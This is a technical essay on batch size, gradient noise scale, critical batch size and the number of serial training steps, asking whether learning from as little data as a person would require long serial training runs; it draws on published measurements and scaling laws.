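# Does sample-efficient learning require small batches and long serial training runs?

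## Data, batch size and serial steps

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, counting repeated examples only once. Today's AI systems are less sample-efficient than people. Developers train large language models on trillions of words of text, while a person learns to talk, read and reason from perhaps a few hundred million. People also take in their experience in sequence over many years, whereas a model in training processes millions of words at once on thousands of chips. These contrasts suggest that an AI that learned from as little data as a person would have to learn in small steps, one after another, and that extra chips could do little to shorten its training. Whether that follows depends on how training works.

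### How a training run is built up

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs examples through it, measures its errors with a number called the loss, and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the new values. Each round of adjustments is called a step, or update.

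A step does not need the whole dataset. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, draws a random group of examples, the batch, and averages their gradients:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate sets how far each step goes, and the batch size is the number of examples averaged over in each step. Language model engineers usually measure batch size in tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that software splits text into. An epoch is one full pass over a fixed dataset. One-pass training, also called online training, uses each example only once.

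Training steps have to run in series because each gradient depends on the parameters from the previous step. The work within a step can run in parallel because each example's gradient can be computed independently of the others. With data parallelism, a hundred chips can each hold a copy of the model, process a hundredth of the batch, and combine their gradients before the update.

An exercise in *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, times training runs at four batch sizes. Each run trains the same simple model on 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements to predict the noise that a wing section makes. The learning rate increases with the batch size. The three smaller batch sizes get two epochs and the full batch gets ten. All four runs end at nearly the same loss, between 0.242 and 0.249.

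| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed | Time per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.2 ms | 3.65 s |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 1.3 ms | 0.38 s |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 1.5 ms | 0.05 s |
| 1,500 | 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 ms | 0.03 s |

Two identities connect the columns:

processed data = batch size × steps

wall-clock time = steps × time per step

Processed data counts an example every time the model trains on it, and wall-clock time is elapsed time, not total computation. Raising the batch size from 1 to 100 leaves processed data at 3,000 examples but cuts the number of steps by a factor of 100. A step on 100 examples takes hardly longer than a step on one, so the run finishes about 80 times faster. The full-batch run takes even fewer steps but must process five times as many examples.

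The same arithmetic applies to large models. According to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on clusters of chips, Meta's Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, and a later model from the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion in batches of about 60 million. The DeepSeek model therefore trained on ten times as much text in about a third fewer steps, roughly 230,000 compared with 350,000 for Llama 1.

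At a fixed batch size, adding chips shortens a run by reducing the time per step, not the number of steps. Hugging Face gives the example of a batch of 4 million tokens, or 1,024 passages of about 4,000 tokens each, on chips that can hold two passages at a time. Each step takes four rounds of work on 128 chips but only one on 512. Data parallelism could extend to 1,024 chips, but no further, because each chip would then have a single passage. Engineers can also split the model itself across chips, though at this scale communication between chips already starts to reduce the gains. The worry about serial training therefore has some basis, because batch size limits how many chips can usefully share the examples in a step, and a smaller batch lowers that limit.

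### Unique and processed data

When a model trains on its dataset more than once, processed data equals unique data times the number of epochs. The two are easy to confuse because much of the theory of large-scale training was developed for one-pass training, where they are equal. Standard scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that these laws have a single term for data, so they predict the same loss for a trillion fresh tokens as for a much smaller dataset repeated until it totals a trillion.

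In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. The first model used about a quarter as much unique data, but both processed practically the same number of tokens, so at equal batch sizes the saving would not shorten the serial run.

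Savings of this kind eventually shrink. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tested models of up to 361 million parameters and found that a token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones between four and ten epochs, and this happened later for models with more training tokens per parameter.

People therefore tend to use the word "data" differently when they discuss batch size than when they compare language models with children. An engineer who warns that a large batch wastes data usually means processed data, since the waste shows up as extra computation. Someone who compares a language model with a child means how much material each had to learn from, which is closer to unique data. Only processed data appears in the identity that determines the number of steps.

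### How much more data models use than people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a widely discussed comparison of how much data people and AI models learn from. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words between birth and adulthood, at about 2,000 words an hour. (Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years gives 210 million.) Frontier models train on "10s to 100s of trillions of tokens", which Patel calls close to a million-fold difference.

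The figures support that only at their upper end. Dividing 10 trillion tokens by 200 million words gives 50,000, and 100 trillion tokens gives 500,000. Reaching a million takes 200 trillion tokens. The estimate also mixes words and tokens. English text typically has about four tokens for every three words, so 200 million words would be about 270 million tokens, which lowers each ratio by about a quarter.

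The human side of the estimate is better supported. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023) put the speech around a child at no more than about a million words a month, or roughly 200 million by age 20. Heavy reading could double that, while the total for people who grow up hearing little language might be as low as 30 million. Frank found that the models of the time were trained on three to five orders of magnitude more language than people receive. Dividing 10 to 100 trillion tokens by the same human bounds gives a ratio between 25,000 and about 3 million. Patel's number is within that range but is less certain than it sounds.

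One objection to the comparison is that people do not start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain long before birth. Evolution would then be the human counterpart of pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, in which it learns from bulk text. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to store a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with only 1–2% coding for proteins, against terabytes for a frontier model. (Three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He suggests that evolution found good settings and good learning objectives, and that the equivalent of parameter training still happens within a lifetime. The genome's size rules out the idea that people inherit knowledge in bulk. But Patel also concedes a good deal, since good settings might be what lets a learner manage with less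 data, and Frank lists inborn constraints of this sort among the candidate explanations.

Patel has a second reply, which seems to me harder to answer.

Even if evolution accounts for the amount of pretraining models need, it does not explain why they need so much more training for each further skill. An educated adult can pick up a new programming language without large amounts of instruction, but a pretrained model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at every practice task under GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

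Another objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel accepts that sight, sound and touch might bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a model trains on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, that would shrink the gap between model and human to a factor of 100 to 10,000. But blind and deaf people lack much of this input and are no less intelligent for it, so he doubts that it explains the gap. The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adds that raw sensory data is extremely redundant, and that training on images as well as text has not much changed how fast models improve with scale. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than hearing people. This argument is weaker, because a child who grows up among fluent signers has plenty of conversation to learn from.

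The dispute is sharpest over prior experience. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but only after sixteen years of watching things move. Patel answers that even with those years included, the teenager has used three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving systems. Critics still think that most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with a network that starts from random parameters, since a network with good internal representations can learn quickly too. This objection has some merit. Gwern observes that in narrow, like-for-like tests, neural networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do, for instance when a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, or when experimenters take away the prior knowledge that people normally rely on. Gwern nonetheless regards the amount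 of data that pretraining needs as a real puzzle.

A more basic limitation of the ratio is that it compares how much data people and models consumed, not how much each would need to reach the same performance. Developers had abundant text, and adding more was usually cheaper than extracting more from each page. Still, Frank wrote in 2023 that language models trained on human-sized amounts of text produced incoherent output at best, so a gap remained even with equal data. Larger models need less data, but Patel estimates that the saving is far too small to close the gap. The ratio probably exaggerates a gap that is still large.

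### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If someone built a model that could learn from 200 million tokens, one pass over that data in batches of 4 million would take 50 steps, compared with about 350,000 for Llama 1. Either the model would have to learn far more from each step than models do now, or the developer would have to use much smaller batches or many epochs. People who expect such a model to train serially usually have one of these changes in mind, but they often argue for it with a claim about something else.

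**Too large a batch wastes data.** Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, adding examples to a batch saves few steps and mostly increases the amount of data processed. But the smallest batch is not necessarily the best. In the wing-noise exercise, batches of 1, 10 and 100 gave almost identical results from the same 3,000 processed examples.

**The most data-efficient training needs more serial steps.** This claim is about getting the most out of a fixed stock of unique data. It would be true if models learned more per example from small batches, or if the best recipe needed so many epochs that it took many more steps than an ordinary run. Gwern speculates that enormous models might generalize as people do if trained for relatively few steps at a high learning rate on small, carefully filtered datasets. If so, the claim would be false, because a short serial run could be very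 data-efficient.

Human-like learning is sequential in how it gathers experience. What a parent says next depends on what the child has just done, and a person has only one lifetime of such exchanges. But a system that has to gather experience in order need not update its parameters after every event, and a developer can run many copies of an AI at once, each with its own stream of experience. Whether what those copies learn can be combined is a separate question from how large a batch should be.

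Forecasters care whether sample-efficient learning requires long serial training runs because more chips would not shorten those runs. The runs could therefore slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips. If sample-efficient training can run in parallel instead, this limit on takeoff speed, the pace at which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, largely disappears.

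## Gradient noise and the cost of large batches

A large batch wastes less data when gradients differ more from one example to the next, because averaging then gives a much better estimate of the overall gradient than a single example does. If every example gave the same gradient, averaging a thousand of them would be no better than using one. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula for the critical batch size. Researchers still use the formula, and much recent work on batch size proposes corrections to it.

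### The gradient as a noisy average

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(θ) its average loss over all the data it might encounter. The true gradient, G, is the gradient of L(θ), a list of one number per parameter. Each training step estimates G with G_est, the average gradient over a batch of B examples.

The estimate is right on average. Its scatter depends on the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the gradients of single examples vary. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the gradient's components, and the other entries record how the components vary together. Averaging B independent examples divides all of this by B:

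average of G_est = G

covariance of G_est = Σ / B

Because variance falls as 1/B, a batch four times as large only halves the typical error. If a model has one parameter, whose gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 30 across examples, a single example gives almost no idea which way to move. An average over 900 examples has a typical error of 30/√900 = 1, as large as the gradient itself. With 90,000 examples the error is 0.1, and more averaging would hardly change the step. The turning point is a batch size of around 900, which is the variance divided by the square of the average gradient, and the general formula is a version of this ratio.

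### The best step size and the noise scale

The harm that noise does also depends on how far each step goes. Let ε be the step size, or learning rate, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a short step along the true gradient, the new loss is approximately

L(θ − εG) ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² GᵀHG

Here |G|² is the sum of the squared components of G, and GᵀHG measures curvature along the gradient. The ε term is the gain from moving downhill. The ε² term reduces that gain because the slope changes along the way, so a large step can overshoot. The step size that best balances the two terms is ε_max = |G|² / GᵀHG.

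A real step has to use G_est. Its average gain is the same, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Its penalty is larger, because the penalty depends on squares and errors in either direction add to it:

average of L(θ − εG_est) ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(HΣ) adds up the gradient's variance with more weight on the sharply curved directions. Choosing the ε that minimizes this expression gives

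best step size = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

improvement in loss = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

where ΔL_max is the improvement from the best noiseless step. B_noise is the gradient noise scale. When the batch is much smaller than B_noise, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. When the batch is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing. At B = B_noise, each step makes exactly half the progress of a noiseless one.

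For a large network, H is too big to compute routinely. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel out and leave the simple noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length, the same ratio as in the one-parameter example. McCandlish and colleagues call the equal-curvature assumption unrealistic, but with it the noise scale can be measured with almost no extra computation. The squared length of a gradient estimate is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B on average. Data-parallel training provides this length at two batch sizes, before and after the chips combine their gradients, and comparing the two gives estimates of both |G|² and tr(Σ).

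When each batch is a small part of the dataset, neither formula depends on the dataset's size, so having little data is not in itself a reason to use small batches.

### Trading steps for data

The formula for improvement implies that 1 + B_noise/B noisy steps make as much progress as one noiseless step. Each noisy step processes B examples, so the total is B + B_noise examples. *Two Clocks* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives the same total for runs whose learning rate suits the batch size.

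The noise scale changes during training, but the totals for a whole run stay simple. Let S_min be the number of steps the run would take without noise, and let E_min be the noise scale added up over those steps. At a fixed batch size,

steps: S = S_min + E_min/B

processed examples: E = E_min + B × S_min

With an enormous batch the number of steps approaches S_min, and with a tiny one the number of examples approaches E_min. Eliminating B gives the trade-off curve:

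(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, which in this model is the average noise scale over the run. The two formulas above give the number of steps and examples needed at any other batch size.

| Batch size | Steps (multiple of minimum) | Processed data (multiple of minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of critical | 101 | 1.01 |
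| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| A hundred times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 82% more data. Raising it further to ten times the critical size uses 5.5 times as much data as training at the critical size and cuts the number of steps by less than half.

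### Why batch size cannot explain the data gap

A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum amount of data, so shrinking the batch further can reduce data use by at most half. Dropping to a hundredth of the critical size cuts data use by just under half but takes about 50 times as many steps.

By Frank's figures for people, language models train on at least 25,000 times as much text as a person takes in. In this model, a run needs 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum data, where B_crit is the critical batch size, so batch size could explain the whole gap only if developers trained at 25,000 times the critical size. The DeepSeek run on 14 trillion tokens used batches of about 60 million tokens. Even if its critical size was 1 million tokens, which is probably too low for such a long run, its batches raised the data requirement by a factor of only 61. Without that excess, the run would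 still have used about 850 times as much text as a person gets.

A better learning algorithm could lower E_min itself. Since E_min equals the critical batch size times S_min, at least one of those two would have to fall. A lower S_min would shorten the serial run, while a lower critical batch size would require smaller batches but no more steps. Suppose that Llama 1's batch of 4 million tokens was exactly critical, and that some future learner could reach the same loss on 270 million tokens with the same S_min. At its critical batch size, it would train on about 770 tokens per step for 350,000 steps, the same number as Llama 1. Extra chips would be of little use to it. The run would need more steps only if S_min rose, and nothing about gradient noise implies that it would.

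This argument covers only how fast the training loss falls, not whether noisy updates also produce models that generalize better.

### Measurements from 2018

To test the trade-off curve, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on images, text and games at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. They recorded how many steps and examples each run needed to reach a given performance, and the curve fitted most of the results well. They then compared the critical sizes from these fits with the simple noise scale. A selection of their averages over whole runs shows how close the two were.

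| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing and rebuilding photos of house numbers (images) | 40 | 2 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits (images) | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying ImageNet photos (images) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting text (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Playing the video game Dota 2 one-on-one (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale differed from the critical batch size by a factor of up to 20, while critical batch sizes varied across tasks by a factor of 75,000. The noise scale is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a task that can use batches of millions from one that can use only hundreds, but too rough for choosing between 1 million and 5 million. For one image classifier, McCandlish and colleagues also estimated the full noise scale, which accounts for curvature, and it was closer to the critical batch size than the simple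 version was.

The noise scale typically grew tenfold or more during a run. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a summary for a general audience, gives an intuitive reason. An image classifier first learns edges and textures, which it can learn from a few pictures. Later it learns about whole objects such as cats and dogs, so many more pictures can each add something new. In the formula, G shrinks as the loss falls, while the variation between examples stays roughly the same.

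Harder tasks also had noisier gradients. The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for simple Atari games, but training a Dota agent took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. Much of the extra experience needed for Dota could therefore be processed in parallel. This is directly relevant to the concern about serial training, but it is evidence about tasks that need more data and may not apply to learners that need less.

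A month earlier, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google had published a larger set of measurements that did not rely on a theory of noise. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), they trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a dataset, a type of model and a training algorithm. They retuned the learning rate and other settings at every batch size, usually with 100 trials, and recorded the fewest steps needed to reach a target error on held-out data.

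All the workloads went through the same three regimes. At small batch sizes, doubling the batch halved the number of steps, which is called perfect scaling. Returns then diminished, and eventually a larger batch saved no steps. Depending on the workload, perfect scaling ended at a batch size anywhere between 16 and 8,192, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to about 65,000. The model and training algorithm seemed to affect these limits more than the dataset did, and dataset size had no consistent effect.

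Shallue and colleagues also found that adding momentum to gradient descent, so that part of each update carries over into the next, can raise the limit. For one image classifier, momentum raised the largest batch size with perfect scaling from 16 to 256, but it gave no benefit at small batch sizes. The simple noise scale, by contrast, depends only on the gradients at a given point, not on how the training algorithm uses them.

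### OpenGNS and modern networks

The only language models in the 2018 noise measurements were LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have since replaced. In *OpenGNS* (November 2026), Aach, Wang and colleagues released noise measurements from 433 training runs of modern networks. They trained image classifiers, GPT-style language models and diffusion transformers, which generate images. The models had 11 million to 1 billion parameters, and each language model run used 20 billion tokens. All the runs used AdamW, a standard variant of the Adam optimizer.

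Aach and colleagues define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues. For each batch size, they took the learning rate that reached a target loss with the fewest examples. Their critical size is the batch size that needs 20% more examples than the smallest batch they tested. The original definition allows 100% more. On the trade-off curve, training uses 1.2 times the minimum amount of data when the batch is a fifth of the original critical size. If the theory were exact, the noise scale should therefore be about five times the critical size measured in OpenGNS.

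In all three tasks, the noise scale and the critical batch size generally rose together as the loss fell. At equal loss, the noise scale was roughly the same for small and large models. Larger models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses, as McCandlish and colleagues had found with LSTMs. The language models reached noise scales and critical batch sizes of up to about 1 million tokens, compared with tens of thousands of images for the classifiers and hundreds for the diffusion models.

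The noise scale was worse at predicting the actual value of the critical batch size. For classification it was too high, as expected under a strict definition of the critical size, and the gap largely closed when Aach and colleagues allowed an overhead of 50%. For language and diffusion models it was too low at every threshold they tried. A strict definition should have made it look too high, so the theory's error is larger than a direct comparison suggests. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the smallest batch for the two largest language models was already 262,144 tokens, and measuring overhead from such a large batch inflates the critical size.

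The measured noise scale is also sensitive to the learning rate. For the same language model and batch size, changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 shifted the noise scale nearly tenfold. Runs with well-chosen learning rates agreed even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. Most configurations ran only once, although a repeat of the classification runs gave almost identical noise.

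For language models, the noise scale behaves more like a lower bound on the critical batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that it can be too low by several orders of magnitude. When it is too low, training can run more in parallel than the noise scale indicates.

### Where the derivation fails for Adam

The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Merrill and colleagues point out that two assumptions become doubtful with such optimizers: that each step follows the estimated gradient, and that the loss curves equally in all directions.

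When gradients are noisy, Adam behaves somewhat like sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter the same distance. Errors then no longer cancel on average, because a small error can flip a gradient's sign and move the parameter the full distance in the wrong direction. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025), the average movement in the right direction at a fixed learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size until nearly all the signs are correct. In plain gradient descent, the average movement at a fixed learning rate does not depend on batch size.

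This changes the critical batch size, but it probably does not remove the limit on how much data small batches can save. McCandlish and colleagues' analysis of Adam suggests that the learning rate should also rise with roughly the square root of the batch size. Multiplying the two square roots makes progress per step proportional to batch size again, so below some batch size, reducing it further saves hardly any data.

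In *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026), Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues derived a replacement noise scale for sign descent. It is the square of a ratio: the sum of the standard deviations of the gradient's components, divided by the sum of the absolute values of their means. They used this measure, and a similar one for another family of optimizers, to decide when to enlarge the batch while training a language model with 160 million parameters. The runs matched the loss of constant-batch training in up to 66% fewer steps, so the fixed batch size had left some parallelism unused.

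Unequal curvature is harder to correct for, because the best adjustment differs from one direction to another. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through training a language model, which left its loss higher than that of a small-batch control. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. Much of the short-term gap came from a tiny fraction of directions, where the new learning rate did not suit the curvature, and an optimizer that handled those directions better might avoid much of it.

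The derivation also assumes the best possible learning rate at every step, but developers often hold the rate constant for most of a run and lower it only near the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, a paper from January 2026, reports that the trade-off curve does not hold during the constant phase. As the number of steps increases, the amount of data needed falls to a minimum and then rises. Very small batches would then need more data than moderate ones, which makes batch size an even less likely explanation for the gap between models and people.

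The trade-off curve can still be useful where the noise scale is not, because researchers can fit it directly to training runs without measuring noise. *Power Lines* (2025) does this for language models, estimating the minimum data and minimum steps from runs at different batch sizes. The resulting critical batch size depends on the optimizer as well as on the model and its data.

Improving the optimizer can raise the critical batch size and also save data. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that Adam and K-FAC, an optimizer that uses more information about curvature, had much larger critical batch sizes than gradient descent with momentum. Both optimizers rescale the gradient, which, unlike momentum, could also reduce the number of steps needed at small batch sizes, and therefore the amount of data. At least in these cases,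 researchers did not have to give up parallelism to make training more data-efficient.

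## How the critical batch size grows in language model pretraining

Gradient noise gives only a rough estimate of a language model's critical batch size. Researchers can measure that size more directly by training the same model at many batch sizes and counting the steps. These experiments also show how the number of serial steps changes with the amount of data.

### Counting steps to a target loss

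In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. Their batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

They first trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, in batches of 256 sequences, and used the loss it reached as its target. This ratio of tokens to parameters is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a DeepMind model from 2022, and it makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They then trained each model at other batch sizes and counted the steps it took to reach its target.

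Most learning rate schedules lower the rate toward a planned end, which a run that stops on reaching a target doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues instead held the learning rate constant after a warmup period and evaluated a running average of the parameters, which smooths out noise much as lowering the rate does. This worked about as well as a standard decaying schedule. They also tuned the optimizer's settings, but did much of this on the 151-million-parameter model and reused the results for the others.

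They define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more data than a small batch does, the same overhead that Aach and colleagues allow in OpenGNS. To find it, they fitted steps = a + b/B for each model. This equation has the same form as the trade-off in the noise theory, and a corresponds to the minimum number of steps, S_min. The table converts their fits to tokens.

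| Parameters | Training data (tokens) | Critical batch size (tokens) | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 380,000 | 1,294 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 490,000 | 1,752 |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 710,000 | 2,095 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 970,000 | 2,460 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1,300,000 | 3,897 |

From the first row to the last, the data increases 14-fold, the critical batch size 3.4-fold and the minimum number of steps threefold. McCandlish and colleagues' looser definition would give critical batch sizes three to four times as large.

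### Separating data from model size

The larger models in the table were also trained on more text, so either model size or the amount of text could explain the trend. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied one at a time.

With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.087, so it was only 22% larger for a model ten times as large. For the 302-million-parameter model, trained on between 1.7 billion and 25 billion tokens, it grew as the amount of data to the power 0.47, which nearly triples it for every tenfold increase in data. Making models deeper instead of wider, or using sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, had little effect on these results.

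In theory, model size should have little effect on the critical batch size. With suitable initialization and learning rates, very wide networks all train in nearly the same way, so beyond some width the critical batch size should stop depending on width. For a simplified regression problem, Zhang and colleagues also derive that it grows with the amount of training data.

In the comparison at fixed data, data efficiency improved without a longer serial run. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same text, so it is more data-efficient, yet the larger models needed neither smaller batches nor more steps to process that text efficiently. The improvement is tiny compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and people.

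This result is hard to reconcile with the noise measurements in OpenGNS, where the noise scale depended mainly on the loss. If the critical batch size also depended mainly on the loss, it should have been noticeably larger for the larger models.

### The scaling law and the number of steps

Zhang and colleagues' fitted law for the critical batch size is

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

where B* is in sequences of 512 tokens and D is in millions of tokens. The caption to their table of forecasts gives D in billions, but the forecasts themselves rule this out. For 30 billion tokens, the table lists a critical size of 2,833 sequences. The formula gives 2,912 with D = 30,000, a difference small enough to come from rounding the exponent, and only 113 with D = 30.

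*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates the law with both quantities in tokens, which makes every batch 29% larger than in the original fit. It uses the law to set batch sizes for more than 500 models trained on 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. Its 20% safety margin happened to cancel nearly all of this error.

If the batch size grows as D^0.47, where D is the amount of data, the number of steps in one pass grows as D^0.53, slightly faster than the square root of D.

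| Training data (tokens) | Critical batch size (tokens) | Steps in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 140,000 | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 300,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 trillion | 23 million | 440,000 |

Matching the loss of a small-batch run would take 20% more data, and therefore 20% more steps, in each row.

Cutting the data for one-pass training from 10 trillion tokens to 200 million, roughly what a person hears and reads while growing up, is a 50,000-fold reduction. The critical batch size falls by a factor of about 160, so fewer chips can usefully share each step. The number of steps also falls, by a factor of about 310, so the serial run is shorter too.

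All three rows are extrapolations. The experiments behind the law used between 1.7 billion and 25 billion tokens. The first row has about a ninth as much data as the smallest experiment, and the last has 400 times as much as the largest. The exponent also depends on the overhead used to define the critical batch size. It is 0.48 for a 10% overhead and 0.44 for 50%.

Independent data supports the general pattern. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula in which loss depends separately on model size, batch size and number of steps. The fit used 246 results from another group's training runs with AdamW. From it, Schaipp derived the best batch size, meaning the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data:

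best batch size in tokens = 0.667 × D^0.566, with D also in tokens

For 200 million training tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 33,000 tokens and 6,000 steps. For 10 trillion, it gives a batch of 15 million tokens and 660,000 steps. These batches are smaller than Zhang and colleagues' because they are chosen without regard to saving time. The formula assumes that the best batch size does not depend on model size, so it cannot be used to test that claim, but its predictions closely match the best batch sizes in the data. It predicts the loss itself less reliably, especially for very large and very small datasets.

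Schaipp compares this result with three earlier laws. The exponents in the four laws range from 0.38 to 0.69, so the number of steps would grow at a rate between D^0.31 and D^0.62. The number of steps for a given dataset is therefore uncertain, but all four laws imply that a smaller dataset needs fewer steps.

The law may also underestimate the critical batch size for some current methods. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens, for which Zhang and colleagues' law predicts a critical batch size of 0.9 million tokens. Raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best achievable loss by no more than 0.004. Under a standard scaling law that Schaipp quotes, losing the benefit of a fifth more data would raise the loss by about 0.03. The critical batch size in this setup was therefore probably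 well above 2 million tokens, though the reason can't be determined from the sweep.

A larger uncertainty is whether these laws would apply to a learner as efficient as a person. They describe ordinary models, which learn little from 200 million tokens. The figure of 1,400 steps is an estimate for one efficient pass over that much text with existing methods. Nobody has measured the critical batch size of a system that reaches a frontier model's loss on so little data.

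### Measuring the critical size during a run

Zhang and colleagues' method gives one critical batch size for a whole run, but the noise scale suggests that the critical batch size changes during training. Merrill and colleagues measured it at different points in the training of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

They take a saved copy of a partly trained model and continue training it in several branches, each with a different batch size and a learning rate scaled with the square root of the batch size. After 2 billion more tokens, they compare the losses. The critical batch size at that point in training is the largest batch size whose loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one. This method avoids the noise theory's assumptions about the optimizer and curvature, but it assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall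 behind later.

For OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The similarity between the two models is further evidence that model size has little effect on the critical batch size. The noise scale was far below the critical batch size and, for the larger model, did not follow the same trend.

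The plateau matters when extrapolating to larger datasets. Merrill and colleagues show that if the critical batch size grew with the square root of the tokens processed so far, the best fixed batch size would also grow with the square root of the dataset size, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' law. If the critical batch size stops growing, the best fixed batch size eventually does too, and the number of steps then rises in proportion to the data. With a batch size ceiling of 17 million tokens, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 600,000 steps instead of 440,000. The ceiling would make no difference for a dataset the size of a human's language input.

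But the method might partly explain the plateau. At 17 million tokens per batch, a branch of 2 billion tokens has only about 120 steps to recover from the change in batch size. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that longer branches could give higher estimates, and they chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily.

### Batch size warmup

If the critical batch size starts small and grows, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them during the run, a method called batch size warmup. Merrill and colleagues tested it on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They started with batches of 4.2 million tokens and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of two each time. Pretraining lasted 608 billion tokens, and the learning rate then fell to zero over a final 50 billion. Of two other runs, one kept the smallest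 batch size throughout and the other kept the largest.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 0% | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| 4.2 million, rising to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| 16.8 million | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 |

Batch size warmup reduced the run from about 157,000 steps to 89,000 and ended with a slightly lower loss than keeping the batch small or large throughout. The run with the largest batch throughout took a quarter as many steps as the small-batch run, and its final loss was just 0.002 higher.

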